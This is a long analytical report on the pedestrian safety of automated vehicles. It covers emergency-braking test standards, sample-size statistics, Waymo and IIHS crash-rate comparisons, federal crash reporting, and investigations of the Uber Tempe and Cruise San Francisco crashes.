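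The child test is also demanding. The parked cars may be as close as 2.2 metres to the centre of the approaching car's path, and the child covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels 22 metres in that time. It needs nearly 14 metres to stop at the firm braking rate used earlier (7 metres per second squared), which leaves about 0.6 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes. A tracker that waits half a second to confirm a pedestrian would use almost all of that time.

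But the child dummy appears in only one of the 12 tests, which takes place in daylight. NHTSA reasoned that children very rarely run out from behind parked cars at night, which is a fair reason not to test this scenario in the dark. That reason doesn't apply to a child in plain view in the dark, which no test includes. The public detectors that Li and colleagues audited missed 63% of children in those conditions.

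No dummy uses a wheelchair, a walking frame or a cane, and none crouches or lies on the road. A toddler who has just fallen over in a crosswalk, like Ben Fisher's daughter, does not resemble the adult or child dummy. The standard has no test with reflective clothing, and its pedestrian tests do not include cyclists. Testing takes place on a dry track without rain or fog. Only test equipment is allowed within 7.4 metres of the car's path, so there are no crowds or shopfronts that could interfere with detection.

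AARP, which represents older Americans, asked NHTSA whether a walking speed of 5 km/h was enough to protect people who walk more slowly. The agency answered that slower pedestrians are generally easier to avoid and that the stationary dummy covers the slowest case. This is true of timing, because a slow walker gives the car longer to react. But someone leaning on a walking frame also has a different outline and gait, and a test with an upright adult dummy doesn't show whether the software recognises them.

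NHTSA has a reason to keep the dummies few and simple. A legal standard must be objective and practicable, and two laboratories that test the same car should get the same result. NHTSA (2024), replying to manufacturers who wanted the rule changed, accepts that real roads vary in ways that a federal standard cannot test efficiently. The standard does contain a general duty to brake for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, but only the dummy tests have a measurable pass mark, so a manufacturer with limited engineering time has good reason to concentrate on the two dummies.

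The present deadline is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests show that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. Manufacturers are also challenging the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the industry's main trade group sued in January 2025 and that the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

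Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. Both sides can be right about the facts, because fitting a car with some form of emergency braking is much easier than passing the night tests. Manufacturers struggle most in the conditions where most pedestrians die, which makes the delay easier to justify on engineering grounds but also more dangerous for pedestrians.

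### Euro NCAP and two-wheeled road users

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, awards points but cannot keep a car off the market. NHTSA describes Euro NCAP's emergency-braking tests as similar to the American ones and notes that many cars get full marks. The pedestrian tests in Euro NCAP's 2023 protocols have much in common with FMVSS 127. They cover adults walking or running across the road, a child emerging from behind parked cars and an adult walking along the road. In most of them the car travels at up to 60 km/h, and some of the adult tests are repeated at night.

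Those protocols cover more situations than FMVSS 127 does, including cars that turn across a pedestrian's path or reverse towards one. They also include dummy cyclists and motorcyclists, but no dummy in a wheelchair or lying on the ground.

American researchers have also begun testing cars with two-wheeler dummies. In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*, Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) drove four vehicles at bicycle and motorcycle dummies that were stationary, moving more slowly or braking in the lane ahead. They used dummies from two manufacturers and checked each dummy's radar reflections against international standards. This check matters because a dummy that reflects more radar than a real cyclist would make the car look safer than it is. The vehicles always approached the dummies from behind, so the study does not cover a cyclist crossing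 in front of the car.

### How many runs are enough

Adding a wheelchair dummy to these programmes would be a start, but a few clean runs with it would prove little. Suppose a car has the same chance p of hitting the dummy in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

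The 3 in the 3/n shortcut comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. After five clean runs, the bound is 45% (the shortcut is too rough for so few), so a car that hits the dummy 40% of the time could still pass all five.

Such a requirement is also hard on manufacturers. A car with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. A programme could allow for bad luck by permitting one failure, but it would then need about 474 runs to support the same claim.

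Manufacturers made a related complaint about FMVSS 127, which requires the car to avoid the dummy every time. They asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. The agency refused, and it also refused to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. It had good reason not to allow failed runs, because a car that hits the dummy one time in five would pass a five-out-of-seven test 85% of the time but would get through seven runs without a collision only 21% of the time.

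The formula is also valid only if the runs are a fair sample of the situations the tester wants to learn about. Three hundred runs with one dummy in one wheelchair show only how the car responds to that dummy in that wheelchair. To draw conclusions about wheelchair users in general, the tester would have to vary the chair, the clothing, the direction of travel and the person's size and posture, ideally at random. An unusual movement can make a large difference, as in Jutta Treviranus's example of a person who pushes a wheelchair backwards.

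A programme with ten groups of people, three light conditions and 300 runs for each combination would need 9,000 runs per car model. At ten minutes a run, that is 1,500 hours on the track, or about nine months of full-time testing. No rating body is likely to do this for every new car.

A computer can simulate thousands of encounters overnight, including ones that are awkward to stage, such as a person lying in the road in heavy rain. Simulation can also help check a test's design. The trade group that opposed FMVSS 127 submitted simulation data on the child scenario, and NHTSA corrected that scenario after finding it was harsher than intended for very narrow cars. But a 3/n bound calculated from simulated runs applies only to the simulated world. A simulator would reproduce the Honda's failure to brake for a dummy wearing reflective strips only if somebody had modelled how the strips affect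 the car's sensors, and IIHS discovered that effect on a track. Testers would therefore need to repeat a sample of the simulated runs with real cars, especially for kinds of people nobody has tested before.

### Sampling by numbers or by vulnerability

A programme with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between groups. It could do this by each group's share of pedestrians. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs (a round figure, for illustration), they would get 30 of 3,000 runs, and 30 runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate for that group at about 10%. Giving ten groups 300 runs each would lower the bound to about 1% for every group, if those runs also had no failures.

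The argument for basing tests on casualty numbers is that this directs effort to where most of the harm is. Adults in ordinary clothes on dark roads account for a large share of pedestrian deaths, and a small improvement for them could save more lives than a perfect result for a group with few deaths. NHTSA used this reasoning when it left the child dummy out of its night tests.

But the average then hides failures on rare groups, as it does in detector audits. In the same example, a car that hit every wheelchair user and nobody else would fail only 1% of its runs. A group's share of the population is also a poor measure of its exposure to traffic. Road workers are a tiny share of the population, but they work all day beside moving traffic, in the kind of clothing that some systems fail to recognise.

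A tester can reduce the conflict between the two aims by choosing the sample in one way and weighting the results in another. Survey researchers routinely interview extra people from small groups, then give those answers less weight when they calculate the national average. A test programme could likewise guarantee every group a minimum number of runs, publish each group's result separately, and weight the results by exposure to estimate total harm. Any remaining runs would best go to dummies representing people whom detectors often miss or whom a collision is most likely to kill.

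A minimum below 300 runs would still be useful, because a few runs can reveal that a car is dangerous for a group, even though showing that it is safe takes hundreds. If a car hits a certain kind of pedestrian half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of revealing it. A few runs with reflective strips were enough to expose the problem in the Honda and the Mazda. In an afternoon, a rating body could test dummies representing a wheelchair user, a person with a walking frame and a fallen child.

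## Crash rates of vehicles in service

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven far enough that researchers can compare a count of the people the cars have injured with an estimate of how many people human drivers would have injured on the same streets. Most of the doubt about how much safer the cars are for pedestrians comes from how researchers make that estimate.

### Building a human benchmark

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little so far.

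Some streets are much more dangerous than others, so Waymo also weights the human rate by where its cars go:

benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers injure 0.5 pedestrians per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.18. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark weighted to match is 0.38, more than twice as high. Without the weighting, a robotaxi fleet would look worse just because it does more of its driving downtown.

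The next adjustment accounts for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the human rate from police records is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% figure is a national estimate for all injury crashes, and Waymo accepts that the true share may differ from city to city. It may also differ for pedestrians.

The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi or the human driver's car. This is fair only if robotaxis and human drivers cause such crashes equally often. For example, the comparison omits a crash in which a cyclist swerves around a robotaxi that has stopped abruptly, and falls. Responding to a related concern about its cars stopping unexpectedly in the road, Waymo says that the comparison does count any crash in which a vehicle runs into a stopped Waymo.

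### Injuries to people outside the car

| Road user | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

*Crashes with an injury over 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026, from Waymo. The intervals treat the human estimate as fixed.*

Seven crashes is a small number, and with different luck it could have been four or eleven. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events when the average is μ is

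P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The exact 95% interval for the average number of crashes runs from about 2.8, at which seven or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to about 14.4, at which seven or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. These are 3% and 15.5% of the human figure of 93, so the reduction is between 84% and 97%. Chance alone can't explain the result for pedestrians, but an error in the benchmark could, because the interval is calculated as if the 93 were exact.

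The percentages have changed little as the fleet has grown. For the 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 84% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Most of those miles are also in the June total, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions.

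### An outside count

The obvious criticism is that Waymo evaluated its own safety. The company answers that it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they depend on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They excluded about a quarter of these because they were not real crashes, not on public roads or not under automated control. They then read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might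 have reported 159 of them to the police. This method avoids the 32% correction because it removes minor crashes from the robotaxi data instead of adding unreported ones to the human data.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries the rate was 81% lower. But the study has too few crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to settle anything about them:

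| Road user | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Ratio of rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclists | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclists | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

*Police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, from Teoh and colleagues. The expected numbers follow from their human crash rates.*

All three intervals include 1, the value that would mean no difference. Pooling the groups gives five crashes against about nine expected, with an interval (0.18 to 1.26) that also includes 1. The best outside study therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less overall, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about people on foot or on two wheels.

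The count of one pedestrian crash also depends on a judgement about which crashes are police-reportable. The federal reports for all companies included 39 crashes with a pedestrian, and the team classed only six as possibly police-reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) treats any crash that strikes a pedestrian or cyclist as reportable, a rule that would have kept more of the 39.

Empty cars distort the overall injury figures because their crashes have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between robotaxi crashes and those involving human drivers. It matters much less for the pedestrian figures, because a car can injure a pedestrian whether or not anyone is riding in it.

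### How much depends on the benchmark

The two studies use very different human crash rates. Waymo's 93 expected crashes come to 0.34 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 0.08, about a quarter as high. The underreporting correction explains a factor of 1.5, and geography probably explains most of the rest. IIHS used whole urban regions, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland and the surrounding area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27.

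Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a pedestrian downtown wants to know how the robotaxi compares with the drivers there. But the result depends a good deal on one adjustment. Keeping Waymo's seven crashes and changing the figure for human drivers shows how much.

| Human figure | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| All human-driven cars have pedestrian emergency braking | 68 | 90% | 79–96% |
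| No correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% | 77–96% |
| Two Waymo miles for each human mile replaced | 47 | 85% | 69–94% |
| IIHS's regional rate | 23 | 69% | 37–88% |

*Pedestrian injury crashes over 271.3 million miles under different assumptions, each applied on its own.*

The second row uses the 27% cut in pedestrian crashes that IIHS found for emergency braking. The last row is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, because it compares Waymo's downtown driving with human driving across whole regions, where many streets have few pedestrians. The reduction in pedestrian crashes remains even in this comparison, but the reductions for cyclists and motorcyclists are less certain. At IIHS's regional rates, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with each group, compared with Waymo's nine with cyclists and eight with motorcyclists, and both intervals would include no difference.

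The fourth row covers empty cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, so a one-mile trip that replaces a private car can add two miles of robotaxi traffic. Waymo argues that crashes would rise overall only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. But the threshold depends on how many Waymo miles replace each human mile. Waymo's figures imply that the fleet would have to drive about 13 miles for every human mile it replaced before it injured more pedestrians, so replacing one human mile with two Waymo miles would still reduce pedestrian injuries. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride takes almost no human driving off the road, so there is little to offset the risk it adds.

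The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo has compared its system with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but only in studies of how well each avoids a collision. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

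### What a rate per mile leaves out

A pedestrian faces risk only when a car comes near. The rate per mile therefore combines two quantities:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × injuries per encounter

Two fleets with the same injury rate per mile can pose different risks to each pedestrian they pass. Suppose each fleet injures one pedestrian every 10 million miles, but one works downtown and passes 20 pedestrians a mile, while the other works in a suburb and passes two. The suburban fleet is ten times as likely to injure each pedestrian it passes. A company could also lower its injury rate per mile by routing cars away from busy crossings, without making them any safer around people.

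Waymo's weighting by area deals with part of this problem, because human drivers in the same district meet roughly the same crowds, but it doesn't account for the time of day. The human mileage data are yearly averages, which Waymo says prevents it from adjusting for the hour, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the benchmark may be too low and Waymo's advantage greater than it looks. But there are fewer pedestrians at three in the morning, so Waymo's advantage in risk per encounter could be larger or smaller than it looks.

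Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Waymo groups them with serious injuries and reports about three crashes in that category against 58 expected. It doesn't say how many of the people hurt were outside the car. The human drivers in the IIHS study had one fatal crash every 45 million miles, which implies about six over Waymo's 271.3 million. If, for illustration, a quarter of those killed a pedestrian, the expected number is 1.5. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would then have a 22% chance of killing no pedestrians over that distance. A record without pedestrian deaths would become convincing at around 540 million miles, which Waymo could reach by the middle of 2027 at its present pace.

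Waymo gives no breakdown by age or disability either, although federal investigators are examining a case in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. Even with only seven crashes, a breakdown could allow a rough comparison of how often robotaxis and human drivers injure children. If a tenth of the 93 expected crashes would have injured a child, and one of Waymo's seven did, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 40% to almost 100%. That is wide, but it would be the first such figure for children. A similar figure for wheelchair users would need police forms that record whether the person hit was using a wheelchair.

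The results also cover only five areas, while Waymo was serving 14 cities by September 2026. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examined how far an insurer should carry experience from one city to another. Actuaries handle this with a credibility weight,

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the amount of driving in a city and K is larger when crash rates fluctuate a lot by chance and differ little between cities. The insurer gives the city's own record the weight Z and the average of all cities the weight 1 − Z. With 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over about 116 million miles, the weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46. Even in the city with the most informative record, more than half of the estimate still had to come from the general average. Those were crashes of every kind, and pedestrian injuries are far rarer.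 The paper also notes that each software release can change the risk at a stroke, whereas the human driving population changes slowly. Most of the miles in Waymo's total belong to earlier software.

### Insurance claims

Researchers can check crash rates against insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports or on anyone's reading of crash descriptions. A third-party liability claim is a demand for compensation by someone other than the insured, such as a pedestrian or the owner of another car, so these claims come closer than overall crash counts to measuring harm to bystanders.

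The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, first studied 3.8 million miles of Waymo driving and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. Jang reports that a second study, over 25.3 million miles, found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come simply from running new vehicles.

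The 92% reduction is based on only two injury claims, even fewer than the seven crashes. It implies that about 25 claims were expected, and the interval for the reduction runs from 71% to 99%. The published totals do not separate pedestrians from people in other cars. Claims also depend on liability, so an injured cyclist who believes the crash was their own fault may never make one. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo staff co-wrote it.

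NAMIC, the American mutual insurers' association, says its members still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before they can charge different premiums for automated and human-driven miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### Federal reports and the other operators

The federal reporting order is the only national source that covers every company. It applies to crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Since June 2025, the order has set a minimum for property damage that is closer to the one for human drivers.

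NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects, and it measures risk to bystanders poorly. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Reports give the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people hurt, so a car that hits three pedestrians can look the same as a car that hits one. The companies write the descriptions, and Teoh and colleagues found parts blacked out in nearly all the ones they read.

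Jang measured some of the consequences by using a language model to code the descriptions. In 18 of 241 crashes where the form recorded an injury, the description didn't mention it. The contact points recorded on the form showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle from the company's text in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events. A regulator who relies on the descriptions may therefore underestimate how often the robotaxi struck the other vehicle.

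Jang's paper compares the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage. It covers all the operators that file reports, and its comparison with human drivers includes 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Two differences held under every definition Jang tried. Driverless cars had a smaller share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share) and of single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In rear-end crashes, other vehicles usually ran into the driverless car. The first difference is encouraging for people in other cars, but neither is about pedestrians, whom the coding scheme groups with cyclists, scooter riders and animals. Shares also don't measure crash rates. If a fleet halved its pedestrian injuries and cut all its other crashes by 90%, pedestrians would make up a larger share of its crashes than before.

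Nobody can say how the other companies compare without knowing their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for all other companies, including crashes during test drives with a human supervisor. In driverless operation, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had two crashes with pedestrians and Waymo had one. Cruise may have had a higher rate, since it stopped driverless service in October 2023, but three crashes are too few to establish that. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used mileage that both companies reported to a Californian regulator, and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. That comparison was also poorly suited to measuring harm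 to bystanders, because it classed collisions with cyclists and scooter riders as crashes between vehicles.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily. Tesla must file crash reports under the federal order, but its driverless fleet was too small in mid-2026 for a useful comparison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), citing the American site Electrek, put the fleet's total at 380,000 miles in late July. Human drivers would injure about 0.13 pedestrians over that distance at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with its driver assistance, but those miles are not driverless.

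Chinese robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA only if they happen on American roads, so the IIHS study and Jang's both leave out their large fleets in China. Even with published crash counts, a fair comparison would need Chinese police data and mileage from the same streets, because a Californian benchmark would not apply to a district of Wuhan.

### Measures a regulator could require

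A regulator that wanted to know the risk to bystanders could ask every operator for the following.

| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists injured per million miles | Miles by month, area and time of day, with and without a passenger; the injury to each person |
| Injuries by age and mobility aid | Age group and use of a wheelchair, frame or cane, from police reports or the car's video |
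| Injuries per million encounters | Sensor logs, with one definition of an encounter for all companies |
| Close calls per million encounters | Speeds and positions from the same logs; an outside auditor to check samples |
| Crashes without contact | Reports and video of any crash to which the car may have contributed |
| Third-party claims | Claims and payments from insurers, by type of road user |

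The first row would need little new technology. Teoh and colleagues already recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. They also recommend using the injury scale from American police forms. Companies have reported driverless mileage to a Californian regulator before. Counting each injured person, instead of recording only the worst injury, would add one column to a form. Mileage by street would let the regulator estimate a resident's yearly risk.

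Encounters are harder to define. One workable rule would count a pedestrian whenever the car and the person would pass within two metres of each other in the next three seconds if neither changed speed or direction. Robotaxis already track the people around them, so companies could count encounters from their logs. Ordinary cars don't keep such records, but a robotaxi's sensors also record the human-driven cars around it, and an operator could apply the same rule to them. That would give a human benchmark from the same streets at the same hour, which police data can't provide.

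Injury counts are also slow to show that a system has become more dangerous. At seven pedestrian injury crashes per 271.3 million miles, and about 26 million miles a month, Waymo should average 0.67 such crashes a month. A regulator might investigate after any month with four or more, which would happen by chance about once in 200 months if the crash rate hadn't changed. If a software update tripled the danger to pedestrians, the average would rise to two a month, but the count would reach four in only about one month in seven.

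Close calls are far more common, so they could reveal a bad update in days. The usual measure is time to collision,

TTC = distance to the person / closing speed

A car travelling at 25 mph with a pedestrian 13 metres ahead has a time to collision of about 1.2 seconds. An operator could report every encounter with a time to collision below, for example, 1.5 seconds, including those that end with a frightened parent and no contact, like the one Ben Fisher described. These reports would be useful only if close calls predict injuries, which researchers would have to check by comparing the two across fleets and cities. Companies would also have an incentive to classify awkward encounters as harmless. NHTSA penalised Cruise for failing to report fully on a crash that injured a pedestrian, so the auditor should choose which logs to inspect.

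## Individual crashes and what investigators found

A crash rate counts an injured pedestrian the same way whether the car never detected her, wrongly predicted where she was going, or hit her after another driver had knocked her into its path. Investigators can tell these cases apart using the car's logs, its video and sometimes the company's internal messages. They can also find out what the company knew about the danger beforehand and what it told regulators afterwards. But investigating one crash can't show how often such crashes happen.

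### Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software had labelled her.

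| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
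| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

*How Uber's software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go, from NTSB.*

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph it needed about 38 metres to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and firm braking as before. It was still about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds, when the software first labelled her a bicycle.

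The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, which showed that Herzberg was walking across the road.

Uber had also designed its software on the assumption that pedestrians cross the road only near a crosswalk. The software could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres away. Brick paving on the median looked like a path leading to the road, although signs told people not to cross there. Uber knew that people sometimes crossed mid-block. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators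 told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing this way, and the company trained them for it.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. According to early accounts, including the preliminary NTSB report that Borenstein and colleagues quote, Uber had switched off emergency braking under computer control. The final report is more precise. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software waited one second whenever it detected an emergency. It would then brake firmly only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it could merely reduce the impact speed. The recorded speeds imply that stopping in time would have required an immediate deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. The tyres could deliver about 9 on that road, but Uber's limit was 7. Braking at 7 from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, ignoring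 the moment brakes take to reach full force.

The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The investigators also blamed Uber's management. The company had cut its test crews from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Uber solved this after the crash by changing its radars' frequency. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, later recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

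The NTSB also found that Herzberg had crossed illegally and that methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement. These findings affect how blame should be shared, but they don't excuse the design, because pedestrians regularly cross outside crosswalks and some are drunk, confused or very young. Borenstein and colleagues object to developers who respond to such risks by telling pedestrians to behave better, because this shifts responsibility for a new technology onto people who didn't choose it.

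Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only soften an impact, not prevent it. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

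In a filing to a state regulator, Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, reviewed the same documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions, particularly about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman notes that in Exponent's own analysis, braking when the pedestrian entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. She was then 6.6 metres ahead and the car was doing 18.4 mph. Firm braking at that speed takes 4.8 metres, which leaves only about 0.2 seconds to start braking. A computer might react that quickly, but a human driver typically needs about 1.5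 seconds.

Koopman's stronger argument is that the car had earlier warnings. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be clear by the time it arrived. Almost five seconds before impact, its predictions for her and the Nissan implied that they might collide, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the second impact. If the car had begun responding then, it would have stopped about 15 metres short of where it hit her, even with a half-second delay. Exponent itself names the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

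The car's next actions are less disputed. Its collision detector used lidar to locate her, but at impact the lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which triggered the milder of two responses, pulling over to the outermost lane instead of staying put. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not register this. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator could have reviewed the situation.

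A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because it had recognised a person. Without the slip, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Engineers had designed the manoeuvre to make the car safer after a crash, but it greatly increased the danger to the woman the car had run over.

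### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and more than 100 employees had heard of it before or during that day's briefings. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff who briefed federal and state regulators did not mention it. They planned to rely on the full video to show it, but in three of the meetings internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that had left out the Nissan. The video they showed journalists ended before the dragging.

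Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day. But NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the company left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day written reports, although NHTSA asks on the form for a description of events after the crash. Cruise first included it in a written report a month later, on 3 November. Researchers who rely on these written descriptions, as in the studies of crash rates, would have read only that the car braked and could not avoid a pedestrian.

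Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the review does not discuss General Motors' internal deliberations. The firm also interviewed none of the regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent.

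Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. California's utilities commission added $112,500, according to SFist (2024). These sums are small for a company of its kind, and losing its state driving permit three weeks after the crash did far more damage. The consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage by postal area, its software updates and its known traffic violations every 90 days. Outside researchers lack much the same data for other fleets, and NHTSA gained the right to Cruise's data only after the crash nearly killed a woman.

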